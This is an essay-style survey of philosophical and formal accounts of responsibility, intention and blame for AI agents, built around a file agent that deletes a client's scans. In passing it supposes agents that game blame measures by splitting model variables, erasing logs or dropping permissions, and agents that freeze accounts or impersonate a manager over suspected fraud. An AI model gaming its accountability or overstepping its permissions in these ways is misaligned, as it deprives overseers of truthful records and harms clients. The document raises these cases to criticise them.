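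In the loop version, the side track rejoins the main one before it reaches the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People tend to find pulling the lever less acceptable here. Under the definition, whether the bystander intends the man's death depends on how one writes the model. If being hit and dying are separate variables, she intends the trolley to hit him but does not intend him to die, since his death isn't what stops the trolley. If the model has a single variable for both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model fits someone who can't imagine the man being hit and surviving. An agent that wrote its own model could presumably make an intended harm count as unintended by splitting one variable into two.

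The full definition is more complicated because people can have several aims. Suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and plants a bomb at the table where they will have lunch. If Rufus's death were already settled, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the rough test implies that he intended neither death. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his motive if they were all settled. It also requires an intended result to be the best one the person thought possible. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation is trying to affect whether her patient lives, but she doesn't intend the patient's death even if it happens.

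On this definition, as one would expect, the file agent intended to free space but not to destroy the records, assuming we can treat it as having preferences at all. Knobe's chairman is a harder case. He would have approved the programme whatever happened to the environment, so he intended neither the harm nor the help. A machine using the definition would classify the harm as unintended, whereas most of the people Knobe asked about it called it intentional.

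The trolley case also shows that the degree of blameworthiness can differ greatly from ordinary blame. The bystander gets a degree of 1 for the man's death, because pulling the lever made it certain. A drunk driver who raises the chance of killing a pedestrian by one percentage point gets at most 0.01, even if the pedestrian dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that what they call "blameworthy" may be closer to what other people call "responsible".

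### Beckers's alternative

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines responsibility and leaves blame for later. Beckers treats responsibility for an outcome as necessary but not sufficient for blame. To be responsible, an agent must have controlled her action, the action must have caused the outcome, and she must have believed that she could avoid responsibility by doing something else. He counts an AI system as controlling any action that results from its program running correctly. This is a much weaker requirement than Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness to reasons.

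Beckers rejects the Halpern-Pearl test of causation. In one of his counterexamples, A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C, who shoots only if B doesn't, kills a prisoner. If A had left the gun empty and B had pulled the trigger, C would have held his fire and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved the prisoner, so the test counts A's loading the gun as part of a cause of his death, though it clearly had nothing to do with it. Beckers also borrows a case about a gang leader who orders his gang to join him in shooting someone. They all shoot, and any one of the shots would have been enough to kill. Under the test, the leader is the sole cause, because the death depends only on his decision.

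Under Beckers's own definition, an action causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual facts that guaranteed the outcome and would not have guaranteed it without that action. An action can also cause an outcome through several such steps. A's loading the gun fails this test because a loaded gun that nobody fires does not guarantee the outcome. Beckers also requires that the opposite action would not have led to the outcome by the same route or part of it. Without this condition, an assassin who didn't shoot could count as a cause of the victim's death, because his bullet would have made the victim collapse out of the path of someone else's bullet.

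Beckers also changes what a responsible person must have believed. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach, it matters whether she could have made the outcome less likely. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed in 2012 that it matters whether she could have made it less likely that she would cause the outcome. Beckers gives a case in which the two conditions give different verdicts. An assassin believes there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will flip a switch that sets off a bomb. If he flips his own switch, the bomb is certain to explode. But because of the wiring, his chance of being a cause of the explosion is 0.4 if he flips it and 0.6 if he doesn't. Braham and van Hees's condition would clear him, although he knowingly made the explosion certain.

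Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach goes wrong in the case of a firing squad. If each of ten soldiers is sure that the others will shoot, none of them thinks he can affect whether the prisoner dies, so on their approach none is responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of result, saying that if Jones had been certain of Black's success, his degree of blameworthiness would be zero, even though he poisoned Smith on purpose. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody is responsible. On his definition, a person is responsible if she could have made the outcome less likely, or if she could have made herself less likely to cause it without making the outcome any likelier. Each soldier could have made himself less likely to cause the death by refusing to shoot, so all ten are responsible.

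The difference would matter if the accounting firm ran two cleaning agents and each had good evidence that the other was about to delete the scans. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, both could delete the folder and each have a degree of blameworthiness close to zero. Beckers seems right to hold both responsible, since otherwise agents could escape responsibility by working in pairs. But his definition ignores how burdensome it would be to avoid the harm. An agent that checked the folder carefully and still lost something would be responsible, because asking the owner would have reduced the risk from 0.02 to zero. Beckers leaves it to a later theory of blame to excuse the agent.

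### Dividing blame among several agents

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found a related problem in the case of fishermen who overfish until the stocks collapse. Each fisherman has good reason to think the others will overfish, so his own restraint would change little. His degree of blameworthiness is therefore low, even though the fishermen together could easily have prevented the collapse.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, calculate the blameworthiness of the group and then divide it among the members using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each member's share is the average difference that member makes to the group's blameworthiness when members are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) objects that whoever contributes most to a shared task may end up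 with the most blame.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several such rules. Suppose that the file agent could have cut the risk of loss from 0.30 to 0.02 by checking, that the firm could have cut it to 0 with a backup, and that neither had any other option. If we ignore costs, three of the rules divide the blame as follows.

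| Rule | Agent | Firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution: what each could have improved alone | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Shapley value | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Average participation: what each possible group could have improved, split equally among the members who matter and then averaged | 0.143 | 0.150 | 0.293 |

Marginal contribution assigns nearly twice as much blame as there was risk to remove. But it assigns too little when prevention requires several agents to change their behaviour together. In a simulation with four agents, it assigned no blame when at least two of them had to do so.

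Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule for dividing blame can assign exactly the total, treat equal contributors equally, blame nobody who made no difference, and never blame an agent more for performing better. The Shapley value fails the last condition. In another simulation, one agent could override a second agent's mistakes, and under the Shapley value it could have lowered its blame by acting on a false picture of the second agent instead of an accurate one. Their own rule, average participation, does better on this point but assigns less than the total.

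They also considered a judge who doesn't know exactly how each agent behaved. They wanted a rule that never gives an agent extra blame because of the judge's ignorance, and named this property after William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. Rules with this property exist, but they assign less blame as the uncertainty grows. If an agent's logs are incomplete, such a rule could assign very little blame to anyone.

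In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a stricter, all-or-nothing definition. A party is responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an option that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If two factories each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do so, each could have saved the fish and both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this sharing of responsibility diffusion and worry that each factory will blame the other. If no party had such an option, there is a responsibility gap. Their definition of a gap is narrower than the philosophers', which also covers cases where the only party with such an option is a machine that nobody can fairly blame.

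Changing the order of decisions sometimes closes a responsibility gap. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a man and a woman in matching costumes. They choose separately, turn up in red, white and blue, and are disqualified. None of them could have prevented this alone. If Ann chooses last, knowing what the men picked, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, either man can match her, so responsibility is diffuse.

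Having parties decide in order does not always prevent a responsibility gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to be innocent, neither could have saved him alone, whoever decided first. Jiang and Naumov also proved that checking a large system for gaps or diffusion is, in general, computationally very hard, even if each party acts only once and in a fixed order. Companies that link many agents together may therefore be unable to check in advance that every failure will have someone responsible for it.

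### Planning with responsibility in mind

An agent can also use these definitions before it acts. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attributing responsibility after the event from anticipating it while choosing a plan. In its example, a robot looks after a plant that needs water exactly once a day. The robot waters the plant in the morning, and then it rains in the evening. The robot is responsible for the overwatering in a weak sense, because the plant would have been fine if the robot had done nothing. But it has an excuse, since doing nothing would have failed on a dry day.

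De Giacomo and colleagues call a robot's responsibility for a result inexcusable if the robot could have prevented that result with another plan that would have done at least as well in every kind of weather. They proved that a robot can always find a plan that avoids inexcusable responsibility, although the search can take an enormous amount of computation.

Whether the file agent has an excuse for losing a record depends on its goal. If the goal is only to avoid losing records, never deleting anything does at least as well as any other plan, so every loss is inexcusable. The agent can have an excuse for deleting a file only if its goal also includes freeing disk space. Even then, the definition ignores how likely and how bad each outcome would be, so it can't distinguish a reasonable risk from a reckless one.

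*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility for a crash between two self-driving cars approaching a junction in the snow. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and the second fails with probability 0.6. If neither brakes, they crash. Had both braked, there would still have been a 0.12 chance of a crash, so the cars share the remaining 0.88 of responsibility. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to stop.

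Mu and Najib then let each car choose how often to brake to maximise its reward minus λ times its responsibility, where λ is a weight the designer picks. With λ at 10, they report a stable outcome in which the first car brakes 42% of the time and the second 62.5%. These figures are doubtful because the equations behind them imply no chance of a crash when neither car brakes, whereas a crash is certain in that case in their earlier example. The general idea doesn't depend on these figures, but it does depend on choosing a suitable λ. If λ is too low, a car will take on responsibility for a crash to save time, and if it is very high, a car may give up a lot of useful speed to avoid a small share of responsibility.

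### Which norms apply?

Another example from Jiang and Naumov shows what these definitions leave out. An uncle of one of them braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. Once he had braked, the lorry driver could not have prevented the collision, because the lorry was too heavy to stop in time. The uncle could have prevented it by driving on, so on their definition he alone was responsible. Yet he was trying to obey the law, and drivers generally have a duty to leave enough room to stop. If the model included the lorry driver's following distance, both men would count as responsible, but nothing in it would show that only one of them had done anything wrong.

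Mu and Najib's car example has a similar problem. If the first car's brakes were as bad as the second's, its responsibility for the same crash would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, but people would want to know whose job it was to maintain them. Mu and Najib do not claim to define moral responsibility, and they leave norms for future work. Beckers also sets aside duties that come with a role, such as a captain's responsibility for whatever happens on the ship.

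Anyone who applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formulas has to rely on norms to choose the inputs. To set the probability the doctor should have used, someone must first decide what he should have read. Judging intention also requires a norm. In one of their examples, a man can save two people or one, and he saves the one because rescuing the two would ruin his new shoes. The definition doesn't imply that he intended to spare his shoes unless the modeller compares his choice with the one society regards as moral.

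Assigning costs also involves unstated norms. Suppose that checking the folder would have cost 8 and asking would have cost 9. With N at 10, the agent's degree falls to 0.056. The drop is the same whether the costs represent a crashed server and a lost payroll or a slightly larger computing bill that the developer wanted to avoid, although the first might justify the deletion and the second would hardly excuse it. An engineer could set the costs differently in the two cases, but she would first have to know which reasons are good ones.

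She would also have to decide whether the employee should have asked for a list of files, and whether an agent with permission to delete a folder has a duty to open it first. Engineers can code some duties by hand, as some have done with rules about blame for self-driving cars. But an agent with access to a whole file server will soon find a folder that none of those rules cover.

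## Why might AI systems need a human grasp of responsibility?

An engineer can write a rule to protect the folder "client_records", but can't write one for every folder an agent might find. A new employee can handle unfamiliar folders because she has a rough idea of what would be her fault. There are four arguments that an AI system may need a similar idea. Some are reasons only for the system to predict human judgements, while others are reasons for it to judge or act as people do.

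### Avoiding blame and repairing harm

De Giacomo and colleagues, who devised the plant-watering robot, think any ethical artificial agent should be able to reason about responsibility. Such an agent can foresee when it or other people would be responsible for something, and so avoid exposing itself and them to blame and sanctions. After a loss, it can trace who was responsible and start to repair the damage.

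Tracing responsibility can help an AI agent respond to a loss and prevent another. Suppose a client's scans vanish from a firm's server. If the agent's own command deleted them, it should tell the firm what it did and stop writing to the disk, since new data could overwrite files that are still recoverable. If the disk is failing, the agent should copy everything else to safety. To choose between these responses, the agent only needs to establish causal responsibility. To prevent the next loss, someone also has to work out who neglected a duty. An agent that blamed only itself might never suggest that the firm buy backups.

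Foreseeing blame is more troublesome, because an agent can avoid blame without avoiding harm. It could erase its logs, or let a disk fail because people blame omissions less than acts. Formal measures have similar loopholes. Under the measure Mu and Najib use, a car could reduce its share of responsibility by having worse brakes. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, the file agent could lower its degree of blameworthiness by giving up its permission to open files, but this would not make the scans any safer.

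A defender of the argument can reply that the agent should try not to deserve blame, whether or not it receives any. Erasing the logs would then be pointless, because concealment is a further wrong. Giving up a permission to gain an excuse would be pointless too, just as John could not excuse himself by deliberately looking away from the sign about the treadmill. This reply seems right, but it makes the argument more demanding, because the agent has to judge what blame it would deserve and act on that judgement, rather than only predict how other people will react.

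### Joining a moral community

Philosophers who extend Strawson's account to machines point out that AI systems are entering an existing moral community. Its members can hold one another responsible only if they understand one another's judgements. They are unlikely to redesign this practice for newcomers, and they would struggle to maintain unrelated practices for people and machines. AI systems must therefore fit into the practice people already have.

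This does not imply that present systems can deserve blame. On Pamela Hieronymi's reading of Strawson, full members of a community need the capacities ordinary within it. Among humans, these include feeling resentment and understanding other people's resentment as a demand for better treatment. A system that only imitated these capacities would be exempt, as small children are, however many such systems there were. But non-human members are possible in principle. For example, many people blame the tobacco companies themselves, as well as their executives, for lying about cigarettes.

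*Robots to Blame?* raises a more basic objection. It argues that blaming robots is morally wrong and violates the rational constraints on blame and on related responses such as resentment, forgiveness and punishment. If so, no robot could become a full member by reasoning well.

But AI systems can take part in conversations about responsibility even if nobody can sensibly resent them. Suppose the client asks the file agent why his records are gone. The agent could truthfully answer that the expected cost of deletion was below a threshold, but the client still wouldn't know whether anyone had been careless or whether the firm owed him an apology. To tell him, the agent would have to distinguish an excuse from a justification and know what the firm's duties were.

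The agent could do all this and still reach verdicts that most people reject. An insurance assessor can explain to a driver why she ignores bad luck when judging carelessness, and he can understand her explanation without accepting it. The membership argument therefore supports having a system predict human judgments, since it has to know which of its verdicts will puzzle people. The argument also supports judging with human concepts, but doesn't require the system to reach the same conclusions as people. It gives little support for requiring a system to act on human standards, because a system could explain those standards clearly and still ignore them.

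### Learning what people will sanction

In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) proposed that any robot that works with, helps or looks after people must have moral competence, by which they meant a system of norms, the language to discuss them, and abilities such as moral thinking, feeling and decision-making. In a later chapter, *Learning How to Behave*, they argued that robots need this competence to be safe, accepted and justifiably trusted. A robot that had it would meet all three requirements, but it would first have to learn the norms.

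In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) offer an account of how newcomers learn norms. They define a sanction as any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval, such as praise, gossip or honking a car horn. A norm exists when people throughout a society, including strangers, consistently encourage or discourage a behaviour, mainly because others have done so before.

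They also define what it takes to learn from sanctions. Let o be a situation, a an action, and m an actor's memory. Let m′ be the same memory, except that somebody disapproves after at least one occurrence of a. The actor is sensitive to that disapproval if

p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)

Remembering disapproval of an action makes an actor less likely to do it, even if the disapproval was directed at somebody else. An employee who hears her manager criticise a colleague for deleting a client's folder can learn not to do it herself.

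Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms in this way if they can recognise its sanctions, which is sometimes hard. The anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to express their disapproval more and more strongly.

On this account, groups maintain their norms through sanctions. Many norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, have no agreed wording, so a newcomer has to learn them from what people approve and disapprove of. An AI system that works among people would therefore need to be able to predict their sanctions.

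An AI system needs some grasp of responsibility because people don't punish others for bad results alone. Leibo and colleagues describe a vignette study by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd among the Turkana, nomadic herders in northwest Kenya who raid other groups for cattle. The researchers told participants about a warrior who had failed to contribute to the fighting. Participants were more willing to criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or forbid a daughter's marriage to him if he was a coward than if he was merely unskilled. A system that considered only how much he had contributed would have missed this difference.

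The main objection is that sanctions can also sustain bad norms, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. If the accounting firm's managers scold everyone who reports a mistake, an agent that learns from them will keep quiet about the scans. Users can also teach an AI system bad norms on purpose, as a coordinated group did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Leibo and colleagues suggest checking whether users are trustworthy sources on a norm, and delaying new norms until they pass safety tests. These precautions should help against pranksters but might not against managers who sincerely prefer silence.

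The coordination argument therefore gives an agent good reason to predict the group's judgements but little reason to obey them. The agent has to know that the managers will be angry if it reports the loss, but it needs some other basis for deciding whether to report it. The argument also doesn't require the agent to share the group's judgements. Leibo and colleagues think societies stay together through ways of resolving conflict, even though their members disagree deeply about values.

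### Which harms are the agent's to prevent?

An AI agent with access to a firm's email and accounts may discover harms that other people are about to cause. If it treats every harm it could prevent as its own doing, it has as much reason to stop other people's wrongs as to avoid committing wrongs itself. It might then freeze an account or impersonate a manager because it suspects fraud. Designers who want to rule out such drastic interventions have a reason to give the agent a way to distinguish harms it causes from harms it fails to prevent.

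Bernard Williams, who described the lorry driver's regret, made a related criticism of consequentialism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best results. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he argued that consequentialism leads to a doctrine he called negative responsibility. If only results matter, I must be just as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I bring about, even when the harm comes about through another person's choice.

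Williams illustrated this with Jim, who arrives in a small South American town while on a botanical expedition. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, chosen at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim the guest's privilege of shooting one villager himself, after which the others will go free. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg Jim to accept.

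In another of Williams's cases, George is a chemist who needs a job and opposes chemical weapons. An older colleague can get him work in a laboratory that develops these weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post and probably advance the research faster.

Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that measures results by people's well-being, tells Jim to shoot and George to take the job. Williams thought it was probably right about Jim and wrong about George. He objected mainly to its reasoning, which leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". If Jim refuses, twenty people will die as a result, but he will not have made Pedro shoot, and a captain who told him "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying.

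Williams based his case on the difference between one's own projects and other people's. He thought the difference between acts and omissions was important but too unclear to settle hard cases. A utilitarian has to adjust her decisions to whatever other people are planning, so someone with terrible plans can largely determine what she does. If an AI agent had this weakness, anyone who convinced it that something worse would happen otherwise could get it to do almost anything.

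Formal definitions of responsibility can come close to negative responsibility if designers use them carelessly. De Giacomo and colleagues count a robot that lets its plant die of thirst as responsible in a weak, causal sense, because watering would have saved the plant. If a designer treated this as a measure of fault, the robot would be at fault for everything it could have prevented.

Williams's argument applies only partly to machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he was defending integrity, meaning a person's ability to act from her own projects. He thought it absurd to ask anyone to become a mere channel for everybody's projects. But people build file agents to carry out other people's projects, and such an agent may have no deep commitments for consequentialism to violate.

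A designer could still borrow the distinction between what one does oneself and what others do, and define it by the agent's tasks and permissions. But Williams warned against reducing anyone's responsibilities to a role, and he thought it would be inadequate for Jim to reply that the shooting was none of his business. An agent that found plans for a murder while tidying a disk, and carried on tidying, would have too narrow a view of its responsibilities.

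Consequentialists can reply that good results already require restraint. The agent may be mistaken about the fraud, freezing an account may hurt innocent people, and clients may stop trusting firms that use such agents. Williams gave little weight to the example Jim would set, because hardly anyone else would ever be in his position. Such side effects should matter more with AI systems, since thousands of copies of a model may encounter similar evidence and make the same mistake. A consequentialist agent could therefore follow a rule against drastic intervention without giving special weight to its own actions.

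However, the agent might not follow the rule when it mattered. Smart regarded moral rules as rules of thumb, useful mainly for saving time. Williams pointed out that once a utilitarian sees that breaking such a rule would do more good, she has no reason to keep it. An agent that wrongly believed it had found a fraud would abandon the rule just when people most needed the agent to hold back. Its developer could train it to obey the rule even then, perhaps for consequentialist reasons. But the agent would then be treating its own actions as special, which is what the argument supports.

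MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* suggests another consequentialist reply, that Jim's act might be as wrong as Pedro's but less blameworthy because his motives are better. This could explain why people react differently to the two men, but it doesn't help Jim decide whether to shoot. The same notes raise the question of whether our duty to send famine relief depends on the famine's cause, such as drought or government corruption. It is hard to see why it should. The idea of "my doing" is therefore more convincing as a limit on what an agent may do to prevent harm than as a reason not to help.

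Woodard (2007), in *What Pedro could do*, diagnoses Jim's case differently. He thinks act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results, underrates the importance of what Pedro could do. An AI agent could make a similar mistake by treating a suspected fraud as certain to go ahead unless the agent intervenes, when the person responsible might stop if asked about the payment.

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) points out that Williams has nothing constructive to tell Jim and George except to consult their commitments, and that utilitarians will ask whether those commitments are worth having. A developer can't avoid that question, because she has to choose which commitments to give the agent.

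This argument mainly supports requiring AI systems to act on human judgements. A system might predict perfectly that people would blame Pedro more than Jim, and still intervene as though all twenty deaths would be its own doing.

### Is prediction enough?

Prediction is probably the easiest of the three demands to meet, since language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people blame and excuse one another. The philosophical debate about psychopaths suggests that prediction may not be enough. Researchers disagree about how well real psychopaths understand morality, but the idealised psychopath in this debate knows exactly what other people blame, and may follow the rules and pass as an ordinary member of the community for years.

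Some philosophers would exempt him from blame because he sees other people's resentment only as a fact about them and can't see it as a demand that gives him a reason to change. Others, including Matthew Talbert, reply that he is still blameworthy because he can show contempt for his victims by treating their interests as unimportant. Neither side needs to claim that his knowledge would restrain him. If he had deleted the client's scans, he would report it only if he expected someone to find out.

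Leibo and colleagues observe that a simple prompt can get a language model to act like a righteous person or like a psychopath. The model presumably has the same information in both roles about what people blame, so this information can't be what makes it behave well.

Nobody can simply program a psychopath to care, but an engineer can link a model's predictions to its actions, for example by blocking any action it predicts most people would blame it for. An agent built this way might behave well in ordinary cases without making any judgements of its own. But it would also copy people's mistakes. If it predicted the reactions of strong partisans, it would give less weight to excuses from the other side. It might also fail to block a deletion that nobody would ever discover.

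The engineer could instead ask the model to predict what fair and fully informed people would say. No survey records their answers, so the model would have to work out what the employee knew, what she could have done and whether her excuse was good. This kind of prediction would be hard to distinguish from judging.

Prediction is also not enough when an AI system does the blaming. Chatbots already refuse requests and tell users off, and Leibo and colleagues count both as light sanctions. Smart, like Schlick, thought people should praise and blame others according to the effects of doing so. Williams objected that people can't do this openly, because blame loses its effect when the people blamed think it is unfair. They want to know whether the blame is justified, which is a separate question from whether it works. Suppose a chatbot told the employee that the loss was her fault only because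 it predicted that this would make her more careful. If she asked whether she deserved the blame, it could not answer honestly without judging for itself whether she did.

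## Why might human judgements be the wrong standard?

Even if the chatbot judges for itself whether the employee deserved the blame, she could ask why it should judge her the way other people would. There are several reasons to think it shouldn't, and separate reasons to doubt that an AI agent should judge its own conduct by the norms people apply to each other.

### Copied mistakes

Distracted people judge accidents more harshly, and strong partisans discount excuses from the other side. A manager with these biases is unfair to perhaps a few dozen people in her career, but a language model that learned them could be unfair to everyone who asks it who was at fault. Each person would see only one answer, so the pattern might go unnoticed for a long time.

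Some philosophers suspect deeper errors than these. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the idea that people hold certain values because those values helped their ancestors survive, whether or not the values were correct. Anger at cheats is a plausible target, because punishing cheats would have helped people survive if it discouraged cheating, even if no cheat deserved to suffer. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what such arguments mean for aligning AI systems with values.

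But people can only find these errors by using other human judgements. We call the partisans biased because hardly anyone would defend their habit on reflection. A developer could train a model on the judgements people stand by after calm thought. This works well for partisan bias but badly for moral luck, because people who have thought about luck for years still disagree about whether Peter, who killed a girl, deserves more blame than Hal, who hit a tree. The debunking argument may also discredit too many judgements. Evolution presumably shaped people's concern for fairness as well as their anger, and a developer who distrusted both would have little left to build a standard from.

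### Retribution

Many people think that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, or at least to face anger, simply because he did wrong. The philosopher Derk Pereboom denies that anyone deserves this. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he tells four stories about Plum, who kills a woman for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they only program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, strict training in his community makes him reason that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. In every story, Plum acts on his own desires and would respond to some reasons not to kill. Pereboom thinks Plum does not deserve blame in the first story, and he can find no difference between any story and the next that would make Plum deserve it in the last.

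Some opponents accept that Plum is to blame even in the first story. Others think the neuroscientists' interference excuses him, though ordinary causes would not. The second reply makes blaming a language model harder to justify, because a developer shaped its dispositions before anyone used it.

A developer may not have to settle this dispute, because Pereboom keeps most of what an AI system would need. He would still ask a wrongdoer why he acted as he did and whether he now thinks it was right, and would still protest to protect possible victims, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character. He gives up only the claim that the wrongdoer deserves harm as payback. A chatbot that followed his view could tell the client that the accounting firm had neglected its backups and owed him an apology, without adding that the director deserved to lose sleep over it.

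Someone who believes in retribution will think this chatbot too soft, but even if she is right, people rarely need a chatbot's help to get angry. If Pereboom is right, a chatbot that encouraged their anger would help them hurt people who did not deserve it.

### Whose judgements?

A developer who wants to copy human judgements also has to decide which humans to copy. LaCroix (2026) argues that we can't ask whether a system is aligned without knowing for whom, to what degree and by what standard. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, sees advantages in aligning AI with moral principles instead of people's instructions or preferences, partly because principles can account for animals and future generations. But this approach still requires deciding who chooses the principles.

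In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three ways to align AI systems with human values: collecting judgements from a large crowd, training a model on people's ratings of its replies, and training it to follow a written set of principles. They argue that when reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy. For example, if most raters treat an honest mistake as a full excuse, the model's answers will reject the minority's view only because fewer raters held it. Models may also be least like people in contested cases, since *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that they can appear to match human choices in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

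Giving up on human judgements would not remove the disagreement, because someone would still have to choose a formula and the numbers to put in it. People also agree about a good deal. Every society that Barrett and colleagues studied treated self-defence and necessity as reducing blame. A chatbot could give a firm verdict on such points and tell the user where people disagree, such as about how much care to expect before a deletion.

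An agent on a file server can't hedge like this, since it either opens a folder or doesn't. But it can often pick the action that the fewest people would object to, and few would object to opening the folder.

### Choices repeated across many cases

An employee might delete a few hundred old folders in her career, while the copies of a popular model might delete ten million. Suppose that one folder in 10,000 holds something irreplaceable worth $1,000, and that opening a folder to check it costs two cents of computing. The employee could never check and still lose nothing, and most people would think her competent. If the model never checks, its users save $200,000 on computing but lose about 1,000 irreplaceable folders, worth $1 million in total.

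This is a reason to judge an AI system's choice by the results one could expect across all similar cases, since the outcome of a single case is weak evidence of whether the choice was good. A developer who rewarded the system for each deletion that turned out well would reward carelessness 9,999 times out of 10,000.

However, human standards already allow for this. Cushman's participants largely ignored the outcome when they rated how wrong an act was, and people judge a company's safety policy by the risks it creates without waiting for an accident. So repetition is a good reason not to copy the outcome effect, but it doesn't show that human judgement in general is unsuitable.

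Expected totals also leave out who bears the losses. Suppose handwritten records take much longer to check, so the model gets the best total by deleting them unread and checking everything else. The few clients who still keep handwritten records would suffer nearly all the losses. A client might put this down to bad luck if one clerk did it, but when every copy of a model does it, the clients are subject to a policy and could fairly demand a justification based on more than the total.

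### Capacities that machines may lack

Blaming a machine may make no sense. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) explains why many philosophers think so. A commuter can blame a traffic jam for making her late, but she can't hold it blameworthy, because it can't act well or badly. On some accounts, blaming someone means judging that he deserves a poor moral grade or has shown ill will. On others, like Strawson's, it involves resentment or indignation. Miranda Fricker thinks that when we blame someone to his face, we mainly want him to feel sorry for what he did. A language model may have no ill will for anyone to judge or resent, and it may be unable to feel sorry.

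This affects what the file agent should say about itself, but not how an AI system should judge the employee, who has all the usual capacities. If the agent can't be blameworthy, the statement "I am to blame" is false and could distract the client from the firm's missing backups.

Answerability requires less. To answer for the lost scans, the agent would need a record of what it did, a true account of why, and the ability to change its behaviour when someone corrects it, but it would not need remorse. A language model can give a plausible reason for a deletion that had nothing to do with why it ran the command. Logs solve part of this problem, because anyone can check in them whether the agent opened a file. But some philosophers tie answerability to a person's own judgements about what is worth doing, and logs don't show whether the agent makes such judgements.

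Someone who defends the human standard can accept most of this. The agent could ask the usual human questions, such as whether it could have foreseen the loss and whether it took enough care, but leave out the guilt.

### Do people hold machines to human norms?

The objections so far come mainly from philosophers, but ordinary people may also think that a machine should sometimes act differently from a human in the same situation. Researchers call this difference a value fork. In such cases, an agent that copied the norms people apply to each other would do something those same people think is wrong for a machine. The right standard might still be a human one, but it would be the norms people hold for machines.

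*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge a human and a robot in the same moral dilemma, using two online experiments with 316 people. A runaway train in a mine is about to kill four miners. A repairman, or a repair robot, can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. People expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the man. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues, in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, far fewer people thought the sacrifice wrong when the robot made it. People also blamed the man considerably more for acting than for holding back, but blamed the robot almost as much for holding back as for acting.

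The difference in blame has held up better than the difference in norms. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found it again in three further studies, where people blamed robots more for inaction than for action and humans more for action than for inaction. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues also describe work by Komatsu and others in which neither the type of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people thought the choice was. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, report that Malle and his collaborators concluded in 2025, after thirteen studies, that people held humans and robots to much the same norms in these dilemmas, and that the main difference was that they blamed humans less for doing nothing. Chen and Xie attribute this leniency to empathy. Most people can imagine freezing at the lever themselves but probably don't imagine a robot doing so.

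The norms for humans and robots may still differ when the one miner's death is the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which more people thought robots should sacrifice someone in this way than thought humans should.

Chen and Xie report that Kneer and Viehoff (2025) asked about sharing out scarce resources, and found that people were more likely to want an AI to choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than to want a human to do so. If two patients need a single dose of a drug and one would benefit slightly more, giving it to that patient produces the most welfare, while drawing lots gives both a fair chance. Preferring that a machine draw lots is roughly the opposite of what Malle's team found in 2015 with a railway dilemma, where people wanted the robot to save as many as possible. So a developer can't sum up people's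 norms for machines as "be more utilitarian".

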